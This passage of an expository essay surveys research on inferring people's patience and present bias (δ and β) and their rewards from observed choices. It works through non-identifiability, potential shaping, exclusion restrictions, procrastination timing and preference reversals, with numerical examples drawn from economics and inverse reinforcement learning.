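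Sometimes a very weak assumption is enough to infer a person's beliefs from their choices. Köszegi and Rabin describe a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. A bet on heads would pay a dollar with probability 0.55 if the next flip lands heads, and a bet on tails would pay a dollar with probability 0.45 if it lands tails. The person bets on tails. If we assume only that they prefer a better chance of a dollar and don't care how coins land, they must believe that tails is more likely, which is false. Knowing about this error helps us interpret their other choices. If the same person arranges to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, they probably like blueberries more.

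Other restrictions favor one answer without any evidence about the person. A commenter on *reward learning summary* suggested an "evolutionary prior", which favors planners that would do better on average if their goals were drawn at random. This counts heavily against the constant planner. But in the 10-or-15 example it also favors accurate forecasters over inaccurate ones, which pushes the observer toward calling the person impatient.

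How much an observer can recover also depends on the form of the restriction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per step shrinks toward zero, they can learn at most which action is best. They can learn more if the person is noisily rational, with a known σ, and the person's estimates converge on the truth. Someone who ends up choosing one film three times as often as another values it more by σ ln 3, or about 1.1σ, so the frequencies reveal the size of each preference as well as its direction. Both cases fix δ at 1, so the observer assumes how patient the person is before seeing any choices.

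## Can patience be measured if people are assumed to plan well?

To measure patience, an observer has to leave δ open and make assumptions about how people plan. Economists and machine-learning researchers mostly assume that people are noisily rational, discount exponentially, and know how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. These assumptions exclude the patient person with shrinking forecasts and anyone who is present-biased. But they still don't identify δ if the rewards are unknown, because a change in rewards can offset a change in patience.

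Economists explain the noise by supposing that people always take the best action but respond to passing influences that the observer can't see. Machine-learning researchers suppose instead that people randomize, as if they valued variety in their choices for its own sake. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, under standard assumptions about the hidden influences, any given action has the same probability under both accounts. No record of situations and actions can therefore show which account is right.

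### Every discount factor fits

Set the noise scale σ to 1. Let V(s) be the value to the person of being in situation s, including everything that may follow, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a there. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + δE[V(s′)|s, a],

where s′ is the next situation and E[V(s′)|s, a] is the average of V over the situations that a might lead to. A noisily rational person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). To make the probabilities add up to 1, we divide by the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all the actions. In this model V(s) is the logarithm of that sum. It is higher than the value of the best single action, because having several options is worth something when passing influences can favor any of them. So

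log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and substituting for Q(s, a) gives

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − δE[V(s′)|s, a].

The observer knows π and where the actions lead, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function. For any V and any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, the last formula gives rewards for which Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) satisfies the first equation. The exponentials of these Q values add up to exp(V(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1, so V is the value function for these rewards, and it is the only one because δ is below 1. The person then takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which equals the observed π(a|s).

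Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. Observing the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation sum to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one value V(s) for each situation, as well as δ.

If V is set to zero everywhere, the rewards are just log π(a|s), and δ drops out of the formula. Every situation is then worth zero, so there is no future value to discount, and this one reward function reproduces the behavior at every level of patience. Rawat and Rust point out that these rewards always fit perfectly but generally differ from the true ones.

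Once δ is fixed, the remaining freedom is called *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function Φ of the situation and add Φ(s) − δE[Φ(s′)|s, a] to the reward. Over the first two periods of a given path, this adds

Φ(s₀) − δΦ(s₁) + δ[Φ(s₁) − δΦ(s₂)] = Φ(s₀) − δ²Φ(s₂).

The middle terms cancel, and the last term shrinks to zero as the path goes on. Only Φ(s₀) remains, and the person can't change where they start, so their choices stay the same. Kang's notes also set out the converse, that for a known δ and known consequences of each action, two reward functions that produce the same policy can differ only by shaping. The terms cancel only when the factor δ is the same at every step, so the argument doesn't carry over in this form to hyperbolic discounting.

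### Why economists fix δ in advance

Economists knew about the problem before machine-learning researchers did. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace it to Rust, who showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify δ, and to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In Magnac and Thesmar's result, the researcher assumes the reward of one reference action in every situation, such as replacing an engine in Rust's study of a man who managed a fleet of buses. This assumption removes the freedom to shape the rewards but does not determine δ, because for every δ exactly one set of remaining rewards fits the choices.

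Because each δ comes with its own complete set of rewards, a researcher who picks a δ can estimate everything else, which is why many applied researchers pick a value such as 0.95. A good fit doesn't justify that value, because 0.5 would have fit equally well. Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say that most empirical papers either choose δ arbitrarily or assume a convenient formula for the rewards. Abbring and Daljord object that such choices often lack an economic justification, especially since estimates of discount factors vary a great deal between settings and populations.

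### A two-period case

Suppose people can pay a cost c now to receive a benefit b next period, after which nothing more happens. Doing nothing is worth 0. The log-odds of investing, meaning the logarithm of the share who invest divided by the share who don't, are

−c + δb.

If half of them invest, the log-odds are zero and c = δb. If the benefit is 10, they may be patient (δ = 0.9) and face a cost of 9, or impatient (δ = 0.5) and face a cost of 5. The general formula gives the same answer. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) state it in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* for problems with a last period, after which the value is zero. Here V at the start is log 2, so the reward for investing is log ½ + log 2 − 10δ = −10δ.

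The two accounts agree about the present but not about every change one might make:

| | δ = 0.9, c = 9 | δ = 0.5, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share investing now | 50% | 50% |
| Cost falls by 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Benefit arrives one period later | 29% | 8% |
| Benefit rises by 2 | 86% | 73% |

A government needs to know δ if it plans to delay the benefit, but not if it plans to subsidize the cost. Rawat and Rust make the same point about larger models, where some predictions hold under every set of preferences that fits the data and others depend on which set the researcher assumed.

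The last row of the table offers a way to measure δ. Suppose something raises the benefit by 2 and leaves the cost alone. The observer can learn the size of the increase from choices made in the last period, when there is no future left to discount. For instance, a separate group might choose in that period between the benefit and some alternative that has not changed. If their log-odds of choosing the benefit go up by 2, the benefit has gone up by 2. Among the people deciding whether to invest, the log-odds go up by 2δ, from 0 to 1.8 if δ is 0.9 and from 0 to 1 if δ is 0.5. So

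δ = (rise in the log-odds of investing) / (rise in the benefit).

If the share who invest goes from 50 to 80 percent, for example, the log-odds rise by 1.39, and δ is about 0.69.

Economists call the premise that the cost stays the same an *exclusion restriction*, because it assumes that whatever changed does not affect the current reward. Suppose the same event also lowers the cost of investing by 0.8. Then the impatient people's log-odds of investing also rise by 1.8, 86 percent of them invest, and the observer concludes that δ is 0.9. The observer can sometimes detect such a mistake. If 95 percent invested, the formula would give a δ of 1.47, and the observer would suspect that something else had changed. Abbring and Daljord show that, in general, the model fits any data without an exclusion restriction but can fail to fit with one. However, a false restriction may also fit perfectly and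 give the wrong answer.

### When one restriction leaves several answers

Abbring and Daljord find this kind of reasoning in many applied studies, including one of American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 percent of the price of their drugs while their annual spending was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full price up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead and is nearing $2,510 late in the year cuts back before reaching it, while one who thinks only about today waits until the price has gone up. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug is worth as much to someone who has spent $1,500 as to someone who has spent $2,400. Abbring and Daljord find this plausible, although people who have spent more may be sicker and need the drug more.

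Abbring and Daljord prove that in problems with no last period, a restriction like this generally gives a set of separate values of δ. The set is finite if one leaves out values very close to 1, but it may contain more than one value, contrary to what researchers commonly assumed.

The two-period case is simpler because the increase in the benefit is 2 whatever δ is. In a longer problem, the value of reaching a better situation next period includes everything that follows from it, and the observer needs δ to calculate that too. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, a person takes an action 50 percent of the time in one situation and 49 percent of the time in another, though its immediate reward is the same in both. The log-odds differ by 0.04. Either δ = 0.34 or δ = 0.95 would produce this behavior. The future values differ between the two situations by about 0.12 at the lower δ and only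 about 0.04 at the higher one, but the person weights the difference by δ, which gives about 0.04 in both cases.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed another kind of restriction that gives a single answer, 0.31 in this example. But it restricts how two artificial sequences of choices compare, and Abbring and Daljord argue that researchers can rarely tell whether it holds. They add that applied papers often mistakenly cite it as support for ordinary exclusion restrictions.

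An ordinary restriction is enough in some problems, such as those where an action wipes out the effects of the past. For example, a new engine resets a bus's mileage to zero, so the value of replacing the engine is the same however worn the old one was. Even there, the restriction requires the bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which is doubtful. Problems with a known last period are also easier. A restriction on the next-to-last period leaves at most one value of δ, as in the investment case, and a restriction that reaches back five periods before the end leaves at most five.

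A second restriction can also help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows δ to be 0.17 or 0.90 and another allows 0.07 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. This works if the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. When Abbring and Daljord add a little sampling error, the first restriction gives 0.16 or 0.91 and the second gives 0.25 or 0.68. No value then satisfies both, and the values that come close enough lie between 0.10 and 0.28 or between 0.79 and 0.91. A researcher with these data could rule out moderate patience, but could not tell whether the people were very patient or hardly patient at all.

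Schiraldi and Levy propose using the order in which people make their choices. In the standard model, two people who make the same choices in the same situations but in a different order provide the same evidence about their preferences. The order matters if some option is occasionally unavailable and its availability depends on what the person did over at least the last two periods, because today's choice then affects which options the person will have later. Schiraldi and Levy prove that under mild conditions this is enough to identify both δ and the rewards of an exponential discounter. Researchers may be able to observe which options were available, whereas the usual restrictions require them to assume that a reward stayed the same. A history of one period is not enough, so ordinary switching costs, which depend only on the previous choice, often don't identify δ.

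### Several people with the same goals

Another approach is to observe people who want the same things but differ in patience. Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisily rational people have the same rewards and different, known discount factors, their behavior reveals those rewards up to a constant. Shaping no longer prevents the rewards from being identified, because a shaping term that leaves one person's behavior unchanged will usually change the other's.

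The investment case shows how this works. Suppose 88 percent of people with δ = 0.9 invest, and 12 percent of people with δ = 0.5, so that the log-odds are 2 and −2. If both groups face the same cost and benefit,

0.9b − c = 2 and 0.5b − c = −2,

which gives b = 10 and c = 7. But an observer who wrongly believed that the discount factors were 0.8 and 0.6 would find b = 20 and c = 14. These numbers also fit perfectly.

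In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where the discount factors are unknown. One of their examples is an intensive care unit where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. Yao and colleagues treat the faster approach as a sign of a lower δ because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition. This interpretation assumes that the doctors have the same rewards. A doctor who worries more about the harms of long ventilation would also move quickly, and the method would wrongly infer impatience.

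Rawat and Rust cite Yao and colleagues as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different planning horizons, but the original result is weaker. Yao and colleagues prove that if an observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no shared reward function fits, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be false. In their experiments with more than two experts, a reward function could be found for only a small set of discount factors. They conclude that rewards and discount factors are both identifiable in many applications, but they base this on the problems they tried.

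Observing more people does not always help measure patience. In the investment case, each new group adds one share to the data but also one unknown δ, so there are never enough data to determine all the unknowns. If half of a third group invested, its δ would be 0.7 under both the true account and the false one, so adding that group would not help tell them apart. In a problem with many situations, each new person adds many choice probabilities but only one δ, which provides more ways to rule out wrong discount factors.

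### If the planner is wrong

In the investment case, a rise from 50 to 73 percent implied a δ of 0.5. The same rise would occur if people had a δ of 0.9 but forecast next period's benefit at only f = 0.556 of its true size, as the patient forecaster did, because fδ would be 0.5 and the log-odds would still rise by 1. Choices in the last period don't reveal the error, because nobody has to forecast a benefit that is already present. For people with present bias, the same calculation gives βδ, and separating β from δ requires other evidence.

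The noise also matters, because investing is a harder decision than choosing between two things at hand, and people may make it less reliably. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the cost is 9, with σ = 1 in the last period but σ = 1.8 when people decide whether to invest. Half of them invest at first. When the benefit rises by 2, the log-odds go up by 1.8/1.8 = 1, and again 73 percent invest. Abbring and Daljord report a more general result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang. Every δ between 0 and 1 fits the observed choices if researchers assume almost nothing about how the noise is distributed, even when they know the formula for the rewards.

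Rawat and Rust doubt that people plan as well as these models require. They note that chess programs now beat every human player, so people are evidently not perfect optimizers, and that there has been little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly. Every result in this section, including the exclusion restrictions and the comparisons between experts, assumes that people plan as the model describes. An observer who infers δ = 0.5 from the 73 percent has therefore measured these people's patience only if they plan that way.

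## Do procrastination and changes of mind reveal present bias?

People without present bias (β = 1) also put things off and change their minds, because some days are busier than others and because they learn things between making a plan and carrying it out. Someone who files a tax return on the last evening, or who plans to eat fruit and then takes the chocolate, may therefore not be present-biased. Economists have nonetheless used both kinds of behavior to look for a β below 1. Jeffrey Brown and Alessandro Previtero, for example, classified people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

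### Waiting for a better day

In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) study a person who must finish a task by a deadline or face a penalty. Each period, the person learns the payoff from doing the task in that period, which is negative if the task is a chore. The payoffs are drawn independently each period from the same distribution, which the person knows but the observer doesn't. The person discounts quasi-hyperbolically. The observer knows the exact probability that the person finishes in each period if they haven't finished already.

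The assumption that the cost distribution is fixed is meant to help the observer, because any behavior would be easy to explain if the distribution could change from day to day. For example, the cost could be either zero or one, with the chance of a zero on each day equal to the chance that the person finishes that day.

Even when the distribution of costs is fixed, waiting has an *option value* because the cost may be lower tomorrow. Suppose a chore is due by tomorrow and costs 6 on half of all days and 10 on the other half, an average of 8. With δ = 1, a person with β = 1 does it today if today's cost is 6 and waits if it is 10. A person with β = 0.6 counts tomorrow's average cost as only 4.8, so they always wait. If the lower cost is 4 instead of 6, the average falls to 7. The person with β = 0.6 counts that as 4.2, so they do the chore today if it costs 4 and wait if it costs 10. An observer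 who can't see the costs can't distinguish this person from the one with β = 1 who faces costs of 6 and 10, because both do the chore today half the time.

### Every β fits

Heidhues and Strack prove that the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β and δ and however well they foresee their own behavior. With fewer days left, a good day for the task is less likely to come, so waiting is worth less and the person becomes willing to do the task on a worse day.

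Heidhues and Strack also prove a converse. For a sophisticated person, every combination of β and δ above 0 and up to 1 can produce any sequence of completion rates between 0 and 1 that never falls as the deadline approaches, given a suitable distribution of payoffs. The same holds for a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. They expect the same for partly naive people, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

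For the sophisticated person, the distribution can be constructed directly. Most of its possible payoffs equal the value of waiting in one of the periods, and the probability of each is the amount by which the completion rate rises from one period to the next. The rates can't fall, because that would make a probability negative. The chosen β and δ determine how far apart the payoffs have to be.

A falling completion rate would therefore contradict the model, but only if it came from one person. Suppose some members of a group finish a task in the first of three periods and the rest always wait until the third. The group's rate drops to zero in the second period, even though no individual's rate ever falls.

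In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a driver has ten days to pay a parking fine and loses an extra $5 by missing the deadline. They compare a driver with β = 1 to a sophisticated driver with β = 0.7, for whom the inconvenience of paying follows a different distribution of the same general shape. The two drivers' chances of paying differ by less than one percentage point on every day, and both are slightly above 50 percent on the last day. A rush at the deadline is therefore poor evidence of present bias. Heidhues and Strack add that economists studying parking tickets in New York City found that substantially different values of β could explain when people paid.

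Researchers who estimate β from such data have to assume a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack test this with a simulated person who has β = δ = 1 and five periods to complete a mandatory task. The payoffs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the completion rates are 26, 30, 38, 50 and 100 percent. The observer knows these rates exactly, along with δ and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape. The estimate of β is about 0.82 with a normal distribution, about 0.76 with a logistic one, and between 0.561 and 0.571 with an extreme value distribution. The best-fitting version describes a naive procrastinator with β = 0.817, and it fits so well that a researcher with ordinary data would have no reason to doubt it.

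### Asking what waiting is worth

An observer can learn more by also knowing how much the person would pay, at the end of each period, to keep the chance of doing the task later. With a tax return, this amounts to asking what they would pay to have someone else file it immediately. A patient person who often waits must have a good chance of a much better day for the task, so the value of waiting should fall quickly as the days run out. It falls more slowly for a present-biased person who waits even when there is little to gain.

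The simulated person shows how this limits β. Their values of waiting after the first four periods are 0.48, 0.39, 0.25 and 0. Let v(t) be the value of waiting after period t, p(t) the chance of finishing in period t, and G(t) the average payoff in that period, counting a zero whenever the person waits. For a sophisticated person with δ = 1,

v(t) = βG(t + 1) + [1 − p(t + 1)]v(t + 1).

The last term has no extra β because v(t + 1) already includes it. With the known numbers, βG(2) = 0.212 and βG(3) = 0.234. The difference of about 0.0225 comes entirely from payoffs between 0.25 and 0.39, which the person would accept in period 3 but not in period 2. Such payoffs occur 7 percent of the time, because the completion rate rises by that much between the two periods. Their average is therefore 0.0225/(0.07β), or about 0.32/β. Since this average must be between 0.25 and 0.39, β must be between 0.82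 and 1.28.

Five periods of ideal data are thus consistent with present bias, no bias, and a bias toward the future. With 20 periods, the values of waiting are closer together and confine β to a narrow range around 1 if the observer knows that δ = 1. Heidhues and Strack find that if the observer doesn't know δ, even 20 periods can't rule out β = 0.84. They also assume that the person is sophisticated and that a small sum of money is worth the same to that person in every period.

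### Changes of mind

In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, published in 1998, about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack when choosing a week ahead. When the snacks arrived, the experimenters unexpectedly let everyone choose again, and only about 20 percent chose a healthy one. Unlike in the 10-or-15 example, both choices were among the same snacks for the same day.

People with consistent preferences could do the same, as Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*. Suppose each person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit and a 20 percent chance of feeling overfed and preferring the healthy one by 5. Those who don't know in advance which they will prefer should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know and the other 62 percent do,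 then 38 + 0.2 × 62, or about 50 percent, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, everyone knows, and only 20 percent choose it. About 30 percent of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

Strack and Taubinsky then ask which changes of mind consistent people could never show. A consistent person, in their sense, ranks the options in advance by correct expected value, then picks the best one once they know their circumstances. Strack and Taubinsky mainly consider options with a natural order, such as amounts of work, where the person has a favorite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. If the observer knows the full advance ranking, the only pattern that rules out consistency is preferring A to B in advance but later preferring B to A *every time*. The result also covers any choice between two options.

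This is a weak test. Suppose someone always plans to eat the healthy snack but takes the unhealthy one 99 times out of 100. They are still consistent if they like the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit on those 99 days and the healthy one better by 100 on the remaining day. An observer who knew how strong these preferences can be could rule out more, and Strack and Taubinsky extend their analysis to observers with such information.

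If the observer knows only parts of the rankings, a contradiction can also involve a chain of preferences. Suppose someone prefers 4 to 2 and 1 to 3 in advance, and later always prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. No single pair has been reversed, but the person can't be consistent, because together these preferences rank 4 above 2, 2 above 1, 1 above 3, and 3 above 4. When the options have no natural order, such as different foods, the contradiction may involve lotteries over them. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment on revised choices in which people directly reversed a preference every time or formed such a chain.

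### How much does β depend on what people learn?

Many experiments go further and estimate β from the size of the change. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a person divides a fixed amount of work between two sessions. In advance, they choose to do half in each. When the first session arrives, they can revise the plan, and on average they assign 45 percent of the work to that session, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The observer knows that the disutility of doing a share x of the work is x^γ, multiplied by a number for how hard the session is.

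The usual calculation assumes that, when the first session arrives, the person learns equally important news about how hard each session will be. If γ = 2, β is then 45/55, or about 0.82. Other assumptions about the news fit the same data exactly:

| What the person learns before revising the plan | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both sessions will be | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard the second will be | 0.93 | 1.11 |
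| Only how hard the first will be | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the first will be, with the difficulty growing in the second | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first will be, with the difficulty partly fading in the second | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The estimates differ because sessions in this example are usually moderately hard and occasionally dreadful, so the expected difficulty is higher than the typical difficulty. News about a session therefore usually makes it look easier. If the news is about the second session, even a consistent person will tend to move work there, so β has to account for less of the change. If the news is about the first session, a consistent person would tend to do more work right away, so it takes a stronger present bias to explain why the person observed does less.

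The averages in the example are close to those in a real experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger on dividing up tedious work. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that that experiment's results fit any average β from 0.66 to 1.12, even without the most extreme 20 percent of individual estimates.

Even if people in an experiment learn little in a week, most of their changes of mind may not come from their time preferences. If they did, the same people should change their minds in the same way each time. In a study of food choices that measured revisions twice, stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in those revisions. In the work experiment, they explained at most 2 percent.

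Still, in most published studies, people revise their plans toward whatever is more immediately pleasant, and Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence. To explain the snack choices without present bias, we had to suppose that people have rare but strong desires for healthy food. We would need a similar story for each of the other studies, with the news lopsided in the same direction every time. This pattern makes present bias more plausible in general, but it doesn't provide a value of β for anyone.

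### Putting a price on the change

Strack and Taubinsky recommend asking people to price their choices in money they will receive or give up much later. How hungry or tired someone is today shouldn't affect what a dollar next month is worth to them, so a consistent person's price in advance should equal the average of their prices on the day. Suppose that, when asked in advance, someone would give up $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would give up $5 to get the healthy snack one time in five, and $1 to get the unhealthy snack the other four times. On average, the healthy snack is worth only $0.20 more to them on the day, which is inconsistent with their advance price of $1.

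Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this approach in an experiment published in 2019, in which people said how much they would work for various sums paid later. If someone asks for $10 to do a task when planning ahead, but for $12.50 on average when the time comes, β is 10/12.50 = 0.8. This calculation is valid only if small sums add value in proportion to their size and nothing people learn in the meantime changes the value of the later money.

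It also requires people to forecast the work correctly. Someone with β = 1 who always underestimates how tiring the task will be could give the same two prices. Strack and Taubinsky count such errors as violations of consistency, so their test can detect a violation without showing whether present bias or a bad forecast caused it. They note that people for whom resisting temptation takes effort could fail the test too.

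### Estimating β from a model of health decisions

Economists also estimate β with the kind of model they use to estimate δ. Hanming Fang and Dan Silverman, for example, estimated a β of 0.338 for never-married mothers choosing between work and welfare. Their estimate relied on specific formulas for the rewards. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2010) tried to avoid such formulas by using exclusion restrictions.

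Fang and Wang applied the method to mammograms, which nearly 25 percent of the women they studied did not get as often as doctors advised. In their model, a mammogram has an immediate downside, mostly discomfort and worry, and lowers the risk of death or bad health over the next two years. One exclusion restriction uses whether the woman's mother is still alive or died after the age of 70. This helps predict the daughter's future health, but Fang and Wang assume that it has no effect on how unpleasant a mammogram is for her today. If two women differ only in family history, the difference in their choices should then reflect how much they care about the future.

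They estimated that β is about 0.72 and that women believe their future β will be about 0.99. If so, the women are present-biased and almost completely naive about it. But the exclusion restriction may not hold. A woman whose mother died young may find the test more frightening, which would make it more unpleasant at the time. If that made her less likely to go, the model would understate how much she cares about her future health.

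The mathematics was also flawed. Fang and Wang claimed that their restrictions "generically" identify the model, which normally means in all but exceptional cases. In *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) pointed out that Fang and Wang's definition of the word is much weaker. They gave two examples of models that satisfy it, one in which the data always identify the parameters and one in which they never do. They also showed that Fang and Wang's proof was incorrect and incomplete. We therefore can't be sure that other values would not have fitted as well as 0.72, though 0.72 may still be right.

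### Why β and δ are hard to separate

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020), which appeared online in 2025, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov are more optimistic about what exclusion restrictions can do in principle. They consider people who are sophisticated about their present bias. Without restrictions, every pair of β and δ fits the choices, just as every δ did for exponential discounters. Two exclusion restrictions leave only a finite number of pairs, except in some special cases. Abbring and colleagues think Fang and Wang's model may also turn out to be identified, although the original proof fails.

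In the investment case, raising next period's benefit by 2 increases a present-biased person's log-odds of investing by 2βδ. If the benefit arrives two periods from now instead, the same increase raises the log-odds by 2βδ². Dividing the second figure by the first gives δ, and dividing the first by 2δ then gives β. An observer therefore needs at least three periods to separate β from δ.

Quite different pairs of β and δ produce similar behavior. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the share who invest rises from 50 to 69 percent when the benefit is one period away, and from 50 to 59.9 percent when it is two periods away. Among exponential discounters (β = 1) with δ = 0.4, the share also rises to 69 percent in the first case, and to 57.9 percent in the second. The only evidence of present bias is therefore the difference between 59.9 and 57.9 percent.

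A large enough sample could detect that difference here, where people make a single decision. In Abbring and colleagues' model, people also make choices in the second period. Their first-period choices depend on what they expect to do in the second, which again makes β and δ hard to separate. Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 over three periods. They recovered both parameters from the exact choice probabilities, but when they used the simulated choices instead, the estimates from a hundred repetitions were scattered along the curve where βδ = 0.4. The estimates were fairly precise for the product but not for β and δ separately. An exponential model fitted to the same kind of data gave δ = 0.40.

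Abbring and colleagues say that the same difficulty arose with records of households buying margarine, where they had 3,400 exclusion restrictions based on the assumption that the price of one brand doesn't affect how much a household enjoys another. The 2025 version of their paper leaves out the estimates because the data are proprietary. They conclude that researchers should look for evidence closer to actual preference reversals, such as people's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

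### Using the approach of a last period

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2022) obtains single values for β and δ from how behavior changes as the final period approaches. The main assumption is that a given action in a given situation brings the same reward in every period. If someone in the same situation behaves differently at age 59 than at age 50, it must then be because they have less future left, so the way their behavior changes over the years reveals how they discount.

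The proof also assumes that people are sophisticated and have correct expectations. The researcher must know the distribution of the noise in their choices and enough pairs of actions or situations that bring equal rewards. With J possible situations, the data must cover at least 3J − 1 periods, so a model with five situations needs 14 periods.

Even when all of this is true, the estimates of β and δ are imprecise. Tsubota simulated people with β = 0.85 and δ = 0.9 over 16 periods. With 10,000 people, the estimates averaged 0.83 and 0.89, but the standard errors were about 0.20 and 0.15, so a researcher with one such sample often couldn't reject β = 1. With 2,000 people, both standard errors were around 0.3. The method estimated the rewards much more precisely.

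The results of Tsubota and of Abbring and colleagues both require people to be sophisticated, while Fang and Wang's estimates describe women who are almost completely naive. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting Using a Terminating Action*, have a result that also covers naive people. Like Tsubota, they assume that rewards stay the same over time, but their result also requires an action that ends the decision problem for good. Having a mammogram is not such an action, because the same decision comes up again two years later.

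## If the discount function is known, can the rewards be recovered?

So far, most observers have had to estimate how a person discounts. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer could learn if they already knew this. Their observer knows the discount function d(t), the scale of the noise σ, where each action leads, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. The observer also sees the person's complete policy, so only the rewards are unknown. This observer can learn enough about the rewards to predict what the person will do, but not to say what they would want if they discounted differently.

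### Present-biased people who choose noisily

A noisily rational agent's choices depend on Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. When discounting isn't exponential, this value depends on what the agent expects to do later, so Skalse and Abate define it separately for each kind of planner.

The naive agent adds the immediate reward to the value of the best plan from the next situation onward, using today's weights d(1), d(2) and so on. The sophisticated agent uses the same weights but applies them to what it will actually do once its preferences have shifted. In the gym example, buying a membership is worth 1 to the naive agent and −1 to the sophisticated one, so with σ = 1 the naive agent buys it 73 percent of the time and the sophisticated agent 27 percent.

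The sophisticated agent also needs a rule for ties. An agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one period later. One period earlier, it valued these rewards at 1/2 and 2/3, so it preferred the larger one. The value it placed on reaching this choice therefore depends on how it expected to break the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent will pick each of the tied actions equally often.

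Both agents choose with some noise but expect to make their later choices without it. The people in economists' models, by contrast, know that passing influences will affect their later choices too.

### What behavior determines

Comparing how often the agent picks two actions a and b in the same situation gives

σ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Rawat and Rust start from the same equation for exponential discounters. Choices reveal how much better one action is than another, but not how much each action is worth, because adding 5 to the value of every action in a situation wouldn't change the person's behavior.

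Skalse and Abate prove that only one ambiguity about the rewards remains once the discount function is known. Two reward functions give a noisily rational naive agent the same policy exactly when their Q values differ by an amount Φ(s) that depends on the situation but not on the action. They call this relation *naive potential shaping* (Theorem 7) and prove a corresponding result for sophisticated agents, using *sophisticated potential shaping* (Theorem 6). For exponential discounters, both relations reduce to ordinary potential shaping.

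There is no short formula here for turning Φ into a change in the rewards, as there is in ordinary shaping, because the value of a situation seen in advance is no longer a fixed fraction of its value on arrival. Skalse and Abate instead build the new rewards backward from the end. Where every action ends the episode, they subtract Φ(s) from each reward. Then they go back one step, calculate the value of the future from there under the new rewards, and set the immediate rewards so that every Q value falls by exactly Φ(s). They repeat this until they reach the start. Because the method works for any Φ, an environment with n situations leaves n numbers undetermined, as many as for an exponential discounter with a known δ.

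All the remaining reward functions predict the same policy, so an observer who only wants to predict the person's behavior in the same environment can use any of them. The ambiguity matters to a helper who regards present bias as an error and wants to combine the inferred rewards with a more patient discount function.

### One pattern of behavior, opposite advice

Suppose a person can enrol in an evening course now and, one period later, either sit the exam or skip it. They discount hyperbolically, with d(1) = 0.5. They rarely enrol, but when they do, they almost always sit the exam. They may want the certificate but find the course hard work. Or they may find the course easy and not care about the certificate, but feel ashamed to skip the exam once enrolled.

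| | Wants the certificate | Would be ashamed to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for investing | −6 | −1 |
| Reward for sitting the exam | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for skipping the exam | 0 | −10 |
| Value of investing with d(1) = 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Value of investing with δ = 0.95 | 3.5 | −1 |

Not investing is worth 0 in both columns. When the exam arrives, sitting it is worth 10 more than skipping it in both. In advance, investing is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1 to the person who wants the certificate, and −1 + 0 = −1 to the person who would be ashamed to skip. With σ = 1, each person invests 27 percent of the time and, having invested, skips the exam about once in 22,000 times. Whether they are naive or sophisticated makes no difference, because neither person's preference about the exam changes as it approaches.

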